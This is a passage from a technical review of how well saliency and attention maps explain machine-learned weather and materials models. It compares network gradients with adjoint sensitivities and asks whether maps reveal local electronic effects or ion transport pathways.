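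In a real model, each slope becomes a table of partial derivatives, and the adjoint multiplies by the transpose of each table in turn. A single backward run gives the sensitivity of one forecast quantity to every initial value. Errico (1997), in *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, contrasts this with the older practice of altering the initial state, rerunning the model and comparing the two forecasts. The older method shows the effect of only one change, and another change of the same size in the same area may have a very different effect.

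Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradients in the same way that an adjoint model computes the sensitivities of a physical model, as *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) points out for a network that forecasts the weather directly from observations. A weather network's saliency map is therefore its adjoint sensitivity. If it differs from a physical model's adjoint sensitivity for the same forecast quantity, the two models respond differently to small changes in their inputs, and at least one of them is wrong about the atmosphere.

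### Patches and grid points

Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, two early learned weather models, cut the map into patches and treat each patch as a token. GraphCast and the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO) start from values at individual grid points. GraphCast passes them to a coarser global mesh, and SFNO combines them using smooth waves on a sphere. The learned models that researchers have compared in detail with weather adjoints (SFNO, GraphCast and NeuralGCM) do not use patches, so the evidence about patch tokens comes from experiments on a simpler fluid.

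Physical models and machine-learned models can both give a gradient for every grid value. In a patch-based model, the gradient passes back through the same embedding matrix for every patch, which can produce a repeating pattern in the saliency map even where the atmosphere is smooth.

Forecasts contain patterns of this kind. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes one that repeats every four pixels in a model whose patches are four pixels wide. *Overtone* (2025) reports similar artifacts in several patch-based models of fluids and other physical systems, and changing the learning rate did not remove them. Models without patches can have the same problem. Some forecasts in *WeatherNext 3* (2026) contain hexagons that follow the model's internal mesh. If a feature in a saliency map lines up with the patches or the mesh, a researcher should shift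 the grid and recompute the map before interpreting the feature physically.

### Cyclone Xynthia

A 2014 study used COAMPS, a US Navy physical weather model, to compute adjoint sensitivities for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) computed the corresponding gradients with SFNO. The forecast quantity was the wind's kinetic energy, averaged over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. SFNO forecasts six hours at a time, so they ran it six times and backpropagated the gradient through all six steps.

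The main patterns matched. In both models, the storm's winds depended most on a filament of moisture about 40 km wide inside an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air from the tropics). Adding moisture to the filament strengthened the winds, as did drying the air on either side. The temperature sensitivities followed the same band, and the sensitivities to the north–south wind had the same S-shape west of Portugal. When Baño-Medina and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas moved west, as they should if the prevailing winds carry disturbances east.

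A map with one score per patch could have hidden the filament. On SFNO's grid, a patch of four by four points would be about 110 km from north to south, large enough to contain both the filament and some of the drier air beside it. Summing the gradients in the patch would cancel much of the positive signal against the negative one.

SFNO's strongest sensitivities were weaker than those of COAMPS, and its patterns were blurrier even though its grid was finer. SFNO also had a positive sensitivity high in the atmosphere, for which Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason.

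The most important difference concerns geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure surface. It dominated SFNO's gradients and partly masked the other variables. COAMPS derives geopotential from other variables rather than taking it as a separate input, so the largest part of SFNO's map had no COAMPS counterpart. Geopotential is also closely tied to temperature and pressure, so this is another case of inputs carrying much the same information.

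Baño-Medina and colleagues then added the sensitivity pattern to the initial state, scaled to realistic errors of at most about 1 metre per second in wind and 1 degree in temperature. Kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting the pattern lowered it by about as much. Adding the pattern 20 degrees farther west had little or no effect. These tests confirm that the map described SFNO correctly. However, surface pressure changed less than in COAMPS, which suggests that SFNO had not fully learned how the variables depend on each other.

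Baño-Medina and colleagues call the patterns "remarkably similar" but describe the comparison as purely qualitative. The two models started from different estimates of the atmosphere and used different variables, such as relative humidity in one and specific humidity in the other. The researchers judged the similarity by eye, and a viewer who knows where the moisture should be may overestimate it. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data. It made up only 0.01% of the samples, so the network is unlikely to have memorized it, but the test does not show how reliable the gradients are for a storm the network has not seen.

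### Evidence from other cases

Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and physical sensitivities for forecasts of about 48 hours in over 100 cases. This is much better evidence than a single storm provides, although it comes from a workshop presentation that gives no details of the calculation. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance in one map unexplained by the other.

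GraphCast did worse in a stricter test. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compared it with MPAS-A, a physical model with an adjoint, on how the temperature at one point in a jet stream depended on the state of the atmosphere six hours earlier. Air moving at 50 metres per second travels more than 1,000 km in that time, so the sensitive area should lie well upstream. The MPAS-A adjoint showed an upstream wave pattern in temperature, but GraphCast's temperature sensitivity was confined to the point itself.

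For the east–west wind, GraphCast did have an upstream pattern like MPAS-A's, but with the same spurious spot at the target. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong. A programming error is unlikely, because when Tian and colleagues checked the gradient calculation, two quantities that should be equal agreed to 15 digits.

The spot may come from GraphCast's design. The network predicts the change in the weather and adds it to the current state, so the forecast at each point automatically contains the current value there. In a jet stream, the network has to learn to cancel this contribution. It can cancel it well enough for realistic weather maps and still fail to cancel a tiny change at a single point, which never occurs alone in the training data.

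Tian and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of large-scale motion and uses neural networks only for processes such as clouds and radiation. Its sensitivities had recognizable upstream patterns but were noisy at some heights, and the researchers attribute this noise to the neural networks.

These results do not necessarily contradict those for Xynthia. SFNO is a different network, and averaging over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead smooths out errors that are obvious at a single point after six hours. A network's sensitivities can evidently be reasonable for one question and poor for another.

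### Three equations with exact sensitivities

The physical models in these comparisons are themselves approximations. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoided this problem by using a system whose equations are known exactly. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, to three equations:

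$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The solutions are chaotic, circling one of two lobes for a while and then crossing to the other. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They then compared explanations of its predictions with ones computed from the equations.

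Sensitivity methods measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input, while attribution methods divide the output among the inputs relative to some reference state. The two can give opposite impressions of the same input and both be correct. Between the lobes of the Lorenz attractor, x and y are close to zero, and a tiny change in either can determine which lobe the solution enters. The plain gradient is therefore large there, but gradient times input is small because the input values are close to zero.

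Each kind of method therefore needs its own correct answer. Higgs and colleagues calculated these answers by putting the exact gradient of the Lorenz equations into each method's formula.

| Kind of method | Methods tested | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plain gradient | Exact gradient |
| Attribution with a built-in reference | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation | Exact gradient times the current state |
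| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | Exact gradient averaged along the path from the baseline, times the distance from it |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs. One of its variants, which keeps only positive contributions, agreed less well with the others.

When Higgs and colleagues compared each method with the correct answer for its own kind of method, the signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases, and the correlation between the sizes of the scores was 0.86 to 0.99, excluding one variant. When they used the correct answer for a different kind of method, the signs still agreed in 65% to 76% of cases, but the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Someone who compared integrated gradients with an adjoint could therefore conclude that a good network had learned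 the wrong physics.

The network's explanations were least accurate on the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong gradient. Between the lobes, it has to get the gradient roughly right to forecast at all.

The measure of error may exaggerate this contrast. It compares the directions of the two gradients, and a mistake of a given size changes the direction less where the true gradient is large, as it is between the lobes. The link between forecast error and position was also fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23. But the result is a good reason not to infer correct sensitivities from accurate forecasts, even for a network with an R² of 0.9999.

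### Sensitivity fidelity

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, tested the same idea on a much larger system. They simulated a two-dimensional layer of fluid between a hot plate and a cold one, on a grid of 128 by 64 points. They trained four networks on 50 simulations and tested them on 20 more. The reference sensitivities came from the adjoint of the program that produced the training data, so differences in resolution, variables or initial data could not explain a disagreement between the networks and the reference.

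The forecast quantity was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. For a network's gradient $\hat g$ and the adjoint sensitivity $g$, they calculated

$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat g - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad C = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}.$$

$E$ is the relative error, which is 0 for a perfect map, and $C$ is the cosine similarity. A map with exactly the right pattern but twice the correct strength has $C = 1$ and $E = 1$. Both measures are averages of separate values for temperature and velocity.

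| Network | Forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | Best | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | Second | about 0.3 | close to 2 |
| AFNO | Third | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | Fourth | about 0.3 | close to 2 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But three of the four saliency maps had relative errors above 1, so by that measure they were worse than a map of zeros, which would have a relative error of 1.

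Swin Transformer is the clearest case of a model that predicts accurately but has incorrect sensitivities. In the example Chen and colleagues show, the adjoint map has a continuous band along the edge of a convection current that later enters the target region. The band is mostly of one sign and lies away from the target. Swin's map instead has scattered positive and negative patches, with exaggerated values near the target and small values along most of the band, so someone who interpreted it physically would miss the route by which the heat arrived.

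A network can forecast accurately and still have the wrong slope, because training penalizes errors in the forecast but not in its slope. Suppose the true relationship is y = x and a network learns y = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The network is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11.

Chen and colleagues also changed the initial states by realistic amounts and reran all the models. Each network's gradient correctly predicted that network's response, so the saliency maps accurately described the networks. But the networks' responses differed from the fluid's, and Swin's differed the most. Although Swin forecasts well, a forecaster who used it to work out how uncertainty in today's state affects tomorrow's forecast would get a poor answer.

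The results show that a network can forecast accurately and still have incorrect sensitivities, but not that accuracy and sensitivities are unrelated, since the best forecaster also had the best sensitivities. The ranking applies to these four trained networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that Swin's form of attention breaks up its gradients, but they acknowledge that the networks also differ in size and in how their training went. Patches alone do not seem to explain the poor sensitivities. AFNO and Swin normally use patches and FNO does not, yet AFNO's sensitivities were better than FNO's, and Swin's were about as poor as FNO's.

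### Checks without an adjoint

In the same study, Chen and colleagues applied gradients to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, using a network for which no matching adjoint exists. They averaged the gradients over 11 events and made three other checks. The patterns did not depend on any one of the strongest events, and the gradients predicted the network's response to realistic changes. The sensitive areas also matched known precursors, such as warm water in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds that push warm water towards it.

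The first two checks concern only the network. Swin's gradients also predicted its own responses, but they did not describe the fluid correctly. The third check tests plausibility, so Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, found a similar result with cBottle, a network that generates atmospheric states to fit a given date and map of sea surface temperature. They calculated gradients of the Earth's energy balance with respect to the temperature of each part of the ocean. These gradients agreed well with changes in cBottle's own output, but in the Pacific they were 10 to 100 times as large as those from physical models. One possible cause is that ocean temperature and the date vary together through the seasons,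 so the gradient for temperature alone is incomplete.

### Small changes and imperfect references

Gradients are accurate only for small changes. In the toy model that squares a number twice, raising the starting value from 3 to 4 raises the forecast by 175, but the gradient predicts an increase of 108. Errico notes that meteorologists usually care about changes as large as the uncertainty in their measurements, and that the acceptable size of a change depends on the weather situation and the length of the forecast.

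Backpropagation also has this limit, because it gives the slope at a single point. Baño-Medina and colleagues still hope to use it for forecasts beyond five days, where conventional adjoints usually fail. Doyle and Lloveras capture nonlinear effects by taking many small steps and recomputing GraphCast's gradient after each one. They conclude that the sensitivities are valid for ten days or more, though no conventional adjoint can confirm them at that range.

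In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances can grow until they change the weather across a continent. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) notes that Pangu-Weather damps noise, and cites research showing that its errors grow in a fundamentally different way from those in physical models. A gradient that looks right for a storm may therefore be wrong for finer detail.

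The physical reference can be wrong too. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection and radiation, so GraphCast's tenfold stronger sensitivity to humidity might partly reflect the real effects of those processes. Agreement between SFNO and a physical model is also weaker evidence than it seems that SFNO's sensitivities are correct. SFNO was trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with forecasts from a physical model, so it may have picked up errors that physical models share.

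Studies with GraphCast show that a single case can mislead. For a heatwave in 2021, Vonich and Hakim used the network's gradients to adjust the initial state and fit the forecast to what had happened. The error after ten days fell by 85%. Pangu-Weather's error fell by a similar amount when it started from the same adjusted state, which suggested that the gradients had found real errors in the initial state. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) repeated the procedure for 732 starting times. GraphCast's error fell by 86% on average, but the improvement in Pangu-Weather peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day. Many of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

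Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the initial state. They accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise corrected GraphCast by adjusting its weights. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This is a practical way to separate a gradient's information about the atmosphere from its information about one network. But both networks were trained on ERA5, and the forecasts were scored against ERA5, so the method would miss an error shared by ERA5 and both networks.

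## Telling local electronic structure from transport pathways

Materials scientists usually have no adjoint model to compare a saliency map with, and they may interpret the same highlighted atoms as either a local electronic effect or a transport pathway through the crystal.

### Two kinds of explanation

A band gap is a property of the whole crystal, but a few kinds of atom may supply most of the electronic states at its edges. Explanations based on local electronic structure refer to those atoms and their bonds.

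A long chain of identical atoms, each with one electron to share, illustrates this. Suppose strong and weak bonds alternate along the chain, with strengths $t_1$ and $t_2$. In the simplest quantum model, the gap is $2|t_1 - t_2|$, so strengths of 2 and 1 electronvolts give a gap of 2 electronvolts. A pair of atoms joined by the strong bond alone would have a gap of 4 electronvolts. If the weak bonds strengthened to 2 electronvolts, the chain's gap would vanish, although the strong bonds would be unchanged.

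Atoms that contribute almost nothing to the states at the band edges can matter too. In K₂Ag₂SnSe₄, each potassium atom gives up an electron that helps fill the selenium states. By ordinary electron counting, removing only the potassium would partly empty the top band, and the compound would no longer be a semiconductor.

An explanation based on a transport pathway must also include the sites an ion visits, the hops that connect them, and the hop with the highest energy barrier. *Leveraging transfer learning for accurate estimation of ionic migration barriers in solids* (2025), which trains a graph network to predict these barriers, notes that an ion's mobility depends exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, an extra 0.1 electronvolts slows a hop by a factor of about 50, so one hop with a high barrier can limit the whole route. Conductivity also depends on how many ions can move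 and whether they have empty sites to move into.

### Two links in series

Suppose a current has to pass through two links, one after the other, with conductances $g_1$ and $g_2$. The total conductance is

$$G = \frac{g_1 g_2}{g_1 + g_2}.$$

With $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 10$, $G$ is about 0.909. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial g_1} = \frac{g_2^2}{(g_1 + g_2)^2} \approx 0.826, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial g_2} = \frac{g_1^2}{(g_1 + g_2)^2} \approx 0.008.$$

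A plain gradient map assigns 99% of its total saliency to the first link, although cutting either link would stop the current. The table gives each method's scores, with a baseline of zero where the method needs one.

| Method | Hard link ($g_1 = 1$) | Easy link ($g_2 = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.826 | 0.008 |
| Gradient times input | 0.826 | 0.083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.826 | 0.083 |
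| Shapley values | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Occlusion | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. Widening the hard link by 10% raises $G$ by 9%, while widening the easy link by 10% raises it by less than 1%. But it is a mistake to take the map as evidence that only the hard link matters.

Compare $G$ with the function

$$F = \frac{100\,g_1 + g_2}{121}.$$

In $F$, the links contribute separately, as two unrelated local effects would. At this input, $F$ and $G$ have the same output, gradient and integrated gradients, so all three gradient methods produce identical maps for a pathway and for a sum of local effects. Occlusion distinguishes the two functions, because cutting the easy link reduces $G$ to zero but leaves $F$ at 0.826.

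Real routes can be much more uneven. At room temperature, a tenfold difference in conductance requires a barrier difference of only 0.06 electronvolts. With a difference of 0.2 electronvolts, one link is about 2,300 times as conductive as the other, and gradient times input assigns the more conductive link less than 0.05% of the total. On a heat map, a long route with one high-barrier hop would look like a single important spot, which a chemist could easily mistake for a local electronic effect.

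### Tokens as stand-ins for places and paths

A single token may cover several places in the crystal. *Wyckoff Transformer* (Kazeev, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, WyFormer, that represents a crystal by its space group and its Wyckoff positions. A Wyckoff position is a set of sites that the crystal's symmetry makes equivalent, and WyFormer combines each occupied position and its element into one token. The repeating cell of TmMgHg₂ has 16 atoms but only three such tokens. One of them stands for all eight mercury atoms, so any saliency map of this input must give those atoms the same score.

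Using one token for all equivalent sites is a serious problem for identifying transport pathways. In lithium iron phosphate (LiFePO₄), a common battery cathode, the lithium sites are all equivalent, so a lithium ion's hop starts and ends on the same token. Lithium moves easily along one direction of this crystal and hardly at all along the other two, but a score on the lithium token does not indicate direction.

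Even if every atom had its own token, a saliency map would not be enough to identify a transport path, because a path is a relation between sites and the map gives each token only one number. For example, if a map highlights four sites at the corners of a square, ions might hop along the two horizontal edges or along the two vertical ones, and the map would be the same in both cases.

The description may also contain no token for the bottleneck. Robocrystallographer describes atoms at their resting positions, and the words that MatBERT relied on, such as "tetrahedral", describe an atom's surroundings there. The bottleneck of a hop usually lies between these positions, where an ion squeezes past a few oxygen or sulphur atoms. A description can give every bond length correctly without mentioning the width of that opening. A model might infer the width from other words, but a saliency map could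 then highlight only those words.

### Thermal conductivity without coordinates

WyFormer also predicts a transport property without receiving any distances or a list of neighbouring sites. Kazeev and colleagues used 4,905 compounds, divided into training, validation and test sets. WyFormer's average error for thermal conductivity was 2.20, slightly lower than the 2.25 achieved by the best of five formula-only models. For three other properties, including stiffness, at least one of the formula-only models did better.

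Their explanation is that symmetry and composition already contain much of the information. Crystals with higher symmetry tend to conduct heat better, partly because their vibrations travel faster and scatter less. This relationship concerns whole crystals, and a network can use it without representing a route for the heat. Heat in such materials also travels as vibrations shared by many atoms, so its route is less definite than an ion's.

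WyFormer's accuracy does not show that it learned to reconstruct the missing distances from its input. It could in principle have done so, because more than 98% of the materials in two large databases have a unique combination of elements, space group and positions. But a nearly unique label is also useful for recognizing families of similar compounds.

Wang, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Lattice Thermal Conductivity via Machine Learning Surrogates*, tested WyFormer and 14 other models on calculated conductivities for 6,966 materials. They used three splits. One was random, one tested on crystals whose space groups were absent from training, and one trained on higher conductivities and tested on low ones. The table gives average errors in the natural logarithm of conductivity for four of the models. An error of 0.5 means a factor of about 1.6, and 1.4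 means a factor of about 4.

| Model | Input | Random split | New space groups | Low conductivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiEGNN | Full structure, including bond angles | 0.379 | 0.512 | 1.245 |
| CGCNN | Full structure | 0.523 | 0.652 | 1.294 |
| WyFormer | Elements and symmetry | 0.503 | 0.625 | 1.419 |
| CrabNet | Formula only | 0.523 | 0.674 | 1.422 |

Wang, Yamazaki and colleagues write that the error rises on every split as the input is reduced from the full structure used by CGCNN to symmetry and then to the formula alone. Their results support this only on the low-conductivity split. On the other two, WyFormer had a lower error than CGCNN despite having no coordinates.

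ALiEGNN did clearly better than both, so geometry helps. But the researchers attribute its advantage to bond angles, which describe an atom's immediate surroundings, so even this gain is weak evidence that a network has learned a transport pathway.

### Electronic readings of band-gap maps

The band-gap maps of Wang and colleagues highlighted the bonds between sulphur or selenium and the metals. These maps have the most explicit electronic interpretation, but the team cautions that the scores do not measure how much electronic states contribute.

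Their comparison of networks supports that caution. Networks given richer geometric information, such as bond angles, tended to put more of the score on bonds and less on atoms. Describing each element by its properties instead of its atomic number tended to spread the score over a connected set of atoms and bonds. The crystals were the same each time, so these differences come from the networks.

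In K₂Ag₂SnSe₄, the highlighted bonds ran along a connected backbone of silver, tin and selenium. The network was predicting band gap, which involves no ion moving from site to site, so a connected chain of highlighted bonds is not by itself evidence of transport. If the network had been predicting ionic conductivity, someone could have mistaken the same picture for a transport pathway. The pictures also show only the 15 highest-scoring bonds, which can make a pattern look cleaner than it is.

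The measured data make it harder still to separate structure from composition. When several crystal structures shared the formula of a measured compound, Wang and colleagues used only the one with the lowest formation energy. The networks therefore could not learn from the measured gaps how the gap differs between two structures of one compound, although they may have learned this from pretraining on a larger set of calculated gaps. One could test the electronic interpretation directly by calculating how much each atom contributes to the band-edge states in a few hundred materials and comparing those contributions with the scores.

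*MOFormer* (Cao, Magar and colleagues, 2022) interprets attention maps instead. Its transformer predicts properties of metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals made of metal nodes and organic linkers. The input is a line of text containing the SMILES strings of the building blocks and a short code for the framework's topology, the pattern in which the blocks connect.

Cao and colleagues trained the network on calculated band gaps, then plotted the last layer's attention weights for one material. In one head, every token attended strongly to the metal, and in two others, to the topology code. Several heads highlighted carbon, oxygen and a double bond in the linker. They conclude that the network emphasizes important atoms and the topology, and that this makes its predictions more accurate.

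The map only weakly supports that conclusion. Together, the five heads highlighted nearly every kind of informative token, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the conclusion. The study also doesn't report removing these heads or changing the tokens to see whether the predictions got worse.

The topology code is also hard to interpret, because this single token describes connections throughout the crystal. High attention to it in a band-gap model does not fit a purely local reading, but it does not indicate transport either. Cao and colleagues also think their model relies on topology to predict how much carbon dioxide a framework absorbs, because the model's internal vectors for frameworks cluster by topology. They acknowledge that the text lacks geometry and atomic neighbourhoods, and they pretrained the network to match the vectors of a graph network that receives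 the full structure. The topology token may therefore have come to stand for geometry missing from the text. Replacing the code while keeping the same building blocks would at least show how much the predicted gap depends on it.

### The case for attention scores

*Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, the study of lead titanate films, makes a more careful case for attention. Its inputs are small images of the film, usually nine pixels by nine and about 100 nanometres across, so each token corresponds to an actual location in the film. A network with one attention layer uses each image to predict how the film responds to a voltage at the image's centre.

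For two of the four measured quantities, both attention and SHAP clearly favoured the central pixels. The researchers attribute this to the microscope's tip, which sits there, rather than to the material. They then looked for patterns that the tip could not explain. For the contact resonance frequency, more pixels were important along walls between regions polarized in different directions, where the film's stiffness changes. For the voltage offset of the switching curve, the scores followed regions with opposite polarization, which can have different built-in electric fields. These interpretations are reasonable hypotheses that measurements could test.

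The study also tested attention on artificial spectra with three peaks, where the network had to predict the height of the first. The centre of the high-attention region was typically within 0.08 units of the true peak, compared with 0.31 for SHAP, and its correlation with the true position was 0.97, compared with 0.45. However, attention did not track the peak's height. The researchers suggest that attention works better here than in language models because their networks are simpler and the link between structure and property is more direct, but they concede that the fundamental limitations found in language models still apply.

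Ordinary attention did much worse in *SPEAR*, a later paper by two of the same researchers and others (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026). In a similar test, the network had to predict the height of the third peak. Ordinary attention spread over all three peaks, while SHAP concentrated almost entirely on the correct one. The two papers extract attention differently, one by averaging the weights between all pairs of positions and the other from the step that combines the positions into a prediction. The good result in the earlier paper may therefore depend on the set-up.

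Raghavan and colleagues also used X-ray diffraction patterns from a film whose mix of rare-earth elements varied across it. Ordinary attention mostly followed peak height, whether the target was the position of a particular peak or the thermal conductivity. They then added training penalties for attention that was jagged, too narrow or too broad. With these penalties, the network attended to the correct peak in both tasks with a known answer.

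For thermal conductivity, the modified network highlighted a diffraction peak called the 220 reflection. This led the researchers back to their earlier structural data, which showed that the peak's position varied with a crystal distortion they had already linked to conductivity. That is a good use of an attention map, though the correlation between peak position and conductivity was only 0.32. The result doesn't establish whether the cause is local or a pathway, because a diffraction peak comes from planes of atoms throughout the crystal and each token represents an angle rather than a location.

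Other researchers are more cautious. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) treats its attention maps as qualitative diagnostics and says they do not directly prove a mechanism. Oviedo and colleagues warn in their review that saliency and attention maps are easy to over-interpret, especially when people are looking for physical explanations.

The same review shows how tempting these readings are. It reports that in a network predicting band gaps from composition, silicon "paid attention" to elements that donate electrons to it, and it says this finding has clear physical correlations. The review also recommends checking what the map highlights for classes other than the predicted one. For materials, one could train a network to predict both band gap and ionic conductivity, then compare the two maps for the same crystal. If both highlight the same atoms, the highlighting is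 not specific to either property.

### An independent map of ion routes

To check whether a saliency map shows a pathway, researchers need to know the pathway from another source. *Topo-Spectral Percolation Descriptors for Mechanistic Ion Transport Pathways from Static Crystal Structures* (Roy, Parida and colleagues, 2026) offers a fast way to calculate one. The method uses a single crystal structure to build a network of the sites where the mobile ion can rest and the empty spaces between them. For each possible hop, it estimates a barrier from the repulsion of nearby atoms, their electric charges and their polarization.

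The method then raises an energy threshold and admits every hop whose barrier is below it. A direction opens when the admitted hops first form a route that crosses the cell and continues into the next one. The barrier for that direction is

$$B = \min_{\text{routes}} \; \max_{\text{hops on the route}} B_{\text{hop}},$$

which is the hardest hop on the route whose hardest hop is easiest. The result includes the route, its bottleneck and the atoms around the bottleneck, and takes seconds to calculate.

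Roy and colleagues compared their results with published evidence for eight ion conductors.

| Material | Calculated route | Evidence for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LiFePO₄ | One direction, along a curved channel | Neutron diffraction |
| LiCoO₂ | Two directions, through empty tetrahedral sites | Simulations of lithium hops |
| Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ | Three directions | Neutron diffraction and atomic simulations |
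| Na₃PS₄, cubic | Three directions | Atomic simulations |
| Na₃PS₄, tetragonal | Two directions, with the third much harder | Lower symmetry only |
| Li₆PS₅Cl | Three directions, through windows between cages | Atomic simulations |
| Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, tetragonal | Sites connect in three directions, but all are full | Atomic simulations |
| γ-LiAlO₂ | One direction | Neutron diffraction |

They report agreement for all eight, but for tetragonal Na₃PS₄ they list no separate measurement or simulation of the route. The researchers also knew the mechanisms of these well-studied materials in advance, and they mostly compared the type of route rather than measuring overlap numerically. A blind test on less familiar conductors would be more convincing.

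The energies are useful only for ranking routes. The calculated barrier of 7.19 electronvolts for LiCoO₂ would make the hop practically impossible at room temperature. The method also cannot predict conductivity or describe ions that move together, as they do in tetragonal Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂. Single crystals of Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ conduct about four times as well in one direction as across it, but the method gives all three directions the same barrier. Roy and colleagues argue that the difference in conductivity comes from the rate of motion, not the route, because the measured activation energies are nearly equal.

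Even with these limits, the method provides much of what a test of saliency needs. In LiCoO₂, the easiest direct hop between lithium sites has a barrier of 10.7 electronvolts, higher than the 7.19 electronvolts for the whole route. The route must therefore pass through a position where no lithium rests, and a model that receives only the resting atoms has no token for that position.

*Topological Graph-based Analysis of Solid-State Ion Migration* (2022) finds the lowest-cost route through a periodic network of hops. In *Unraveling Lithium Dynamics in Solid Electrolyte Interphase*, Guan and Cai (2026) use simulated motion at the boundary between an electrolyte and lithium metal to sort the surroundings of lithium atoms into six types and calculate the flow of lithium between them.

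The routes connect types of surroundings rather than fixed places, so the local and pathway explanations partly overlap. Lithium left lithium-rich surroundings more slowly in two sulphide systems but more quickly in an oxide. A saliency map highlighting such surroundings could therefore mark a trap in one material and a fast route in another.

### Tests that could separate the readings

No published study seems to have compared saliency maps for ionic conductivity with independently calculated ion routes, or run any of the other tests below on such maps. The nearest precedents are the spin Hall audit, which checked an electronic explanation with new first-principles calculations, and the comparisons of weather networks with adjoints.

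A sensible first test would use artificial materials whose conductivity follows a known formula. For example, two links with conductance 1 and two with conductance 10 can form two parallel routes of two links each. If the links within each route are equal, the total conductance is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. If each route has one link of each kind, the total is 0.909 + 0.909 ≈ 1.82. A network that only adds up the contributions of separate links must predict the same value for both arrangements, so predicting both totals correctly would show that it uses the connections. The routes in the test materials should be long, because a graph network can easily learn about immediate neighbours.

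A test on a real material should narrow a bottleneck while changing the atoms' surroundings as little as possible, which ordinary substitutions rarely do. Replacing germanium with tin in Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ narrows the bottleneck but also changes the bonding to sulphur, so the two explanations vary together, as composition and coordination do. A defect in LiFePO₄ would separate them better. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that one misplaced atom can block an entire lithium channel, because ions in a one-dimensional channel cannot go around it. Most atoms in a large simulated cell would keep their original surroundings, but lithium could no longer travel the length of that channel. A model that mainly averages local surroundings would probably predict only a small change.

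The reverse test changes the electronic structure while barely changing the route. LiMnPO₄ has the same crystal structure as LiFePO₄, with manganese in place of iron, and similar lithium channels. A first-principles calculation could confirm how much the barrier changes. If the predicted ionic conductivity changes but the barrier hardly does, the model is relying on something other than the channel. LiFePO₄ suits this kind of test because, in the analysis by Roy and colleagues, ions move in one dimension and electrons in three, and their bottlenecks are in different parts of the crystal.

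Scoring tokens in pairs would recover some of the information that single scores lose. For tokens $i$ and $j$, one can calculate

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x \setminus i) - f(x \setminus j) + f(x \setminus \{i, j\}),$$

where $x \setminus i$ is the input with token $i$ masked. For the two links in series, $I_{ij}$ is 0.909, because neither link is any use without the other. For the additive function $F$, it is zero. If the output is simply 1 when a material conducts and 0 when it does not, two links on alternative routes give −1, since either is enough.

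Two neighbouring atoms can also have a high pair score because they share a bond. The informative pairs lie far apart on the same route, especially if equally distant pairs off the route score near zero. A description of 80 tokens has 3,160 pairs, which is manageable, though masking two tokens produces even stranger inputs than masking one. Existing maps do not include pair scores. Wang and colleagues score each bond separately, and the lead titanate study averaged the 6,561 attention weights for each nine-by-nine image down to 81.

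Finally, researchers could compare maps with calculated routes. A model that respects the crystal's symmetry gives equivalent atoms equal scores, so the comparison should use bonds or pairs of sites. In LiFePO₄, researchers could check whether lithium pairs along the open channel score higher than pairs across it. The expected result depends on the method, since gradients should highlight the bottleneck, while occlusion should also highlight the easy hops that the route needs.

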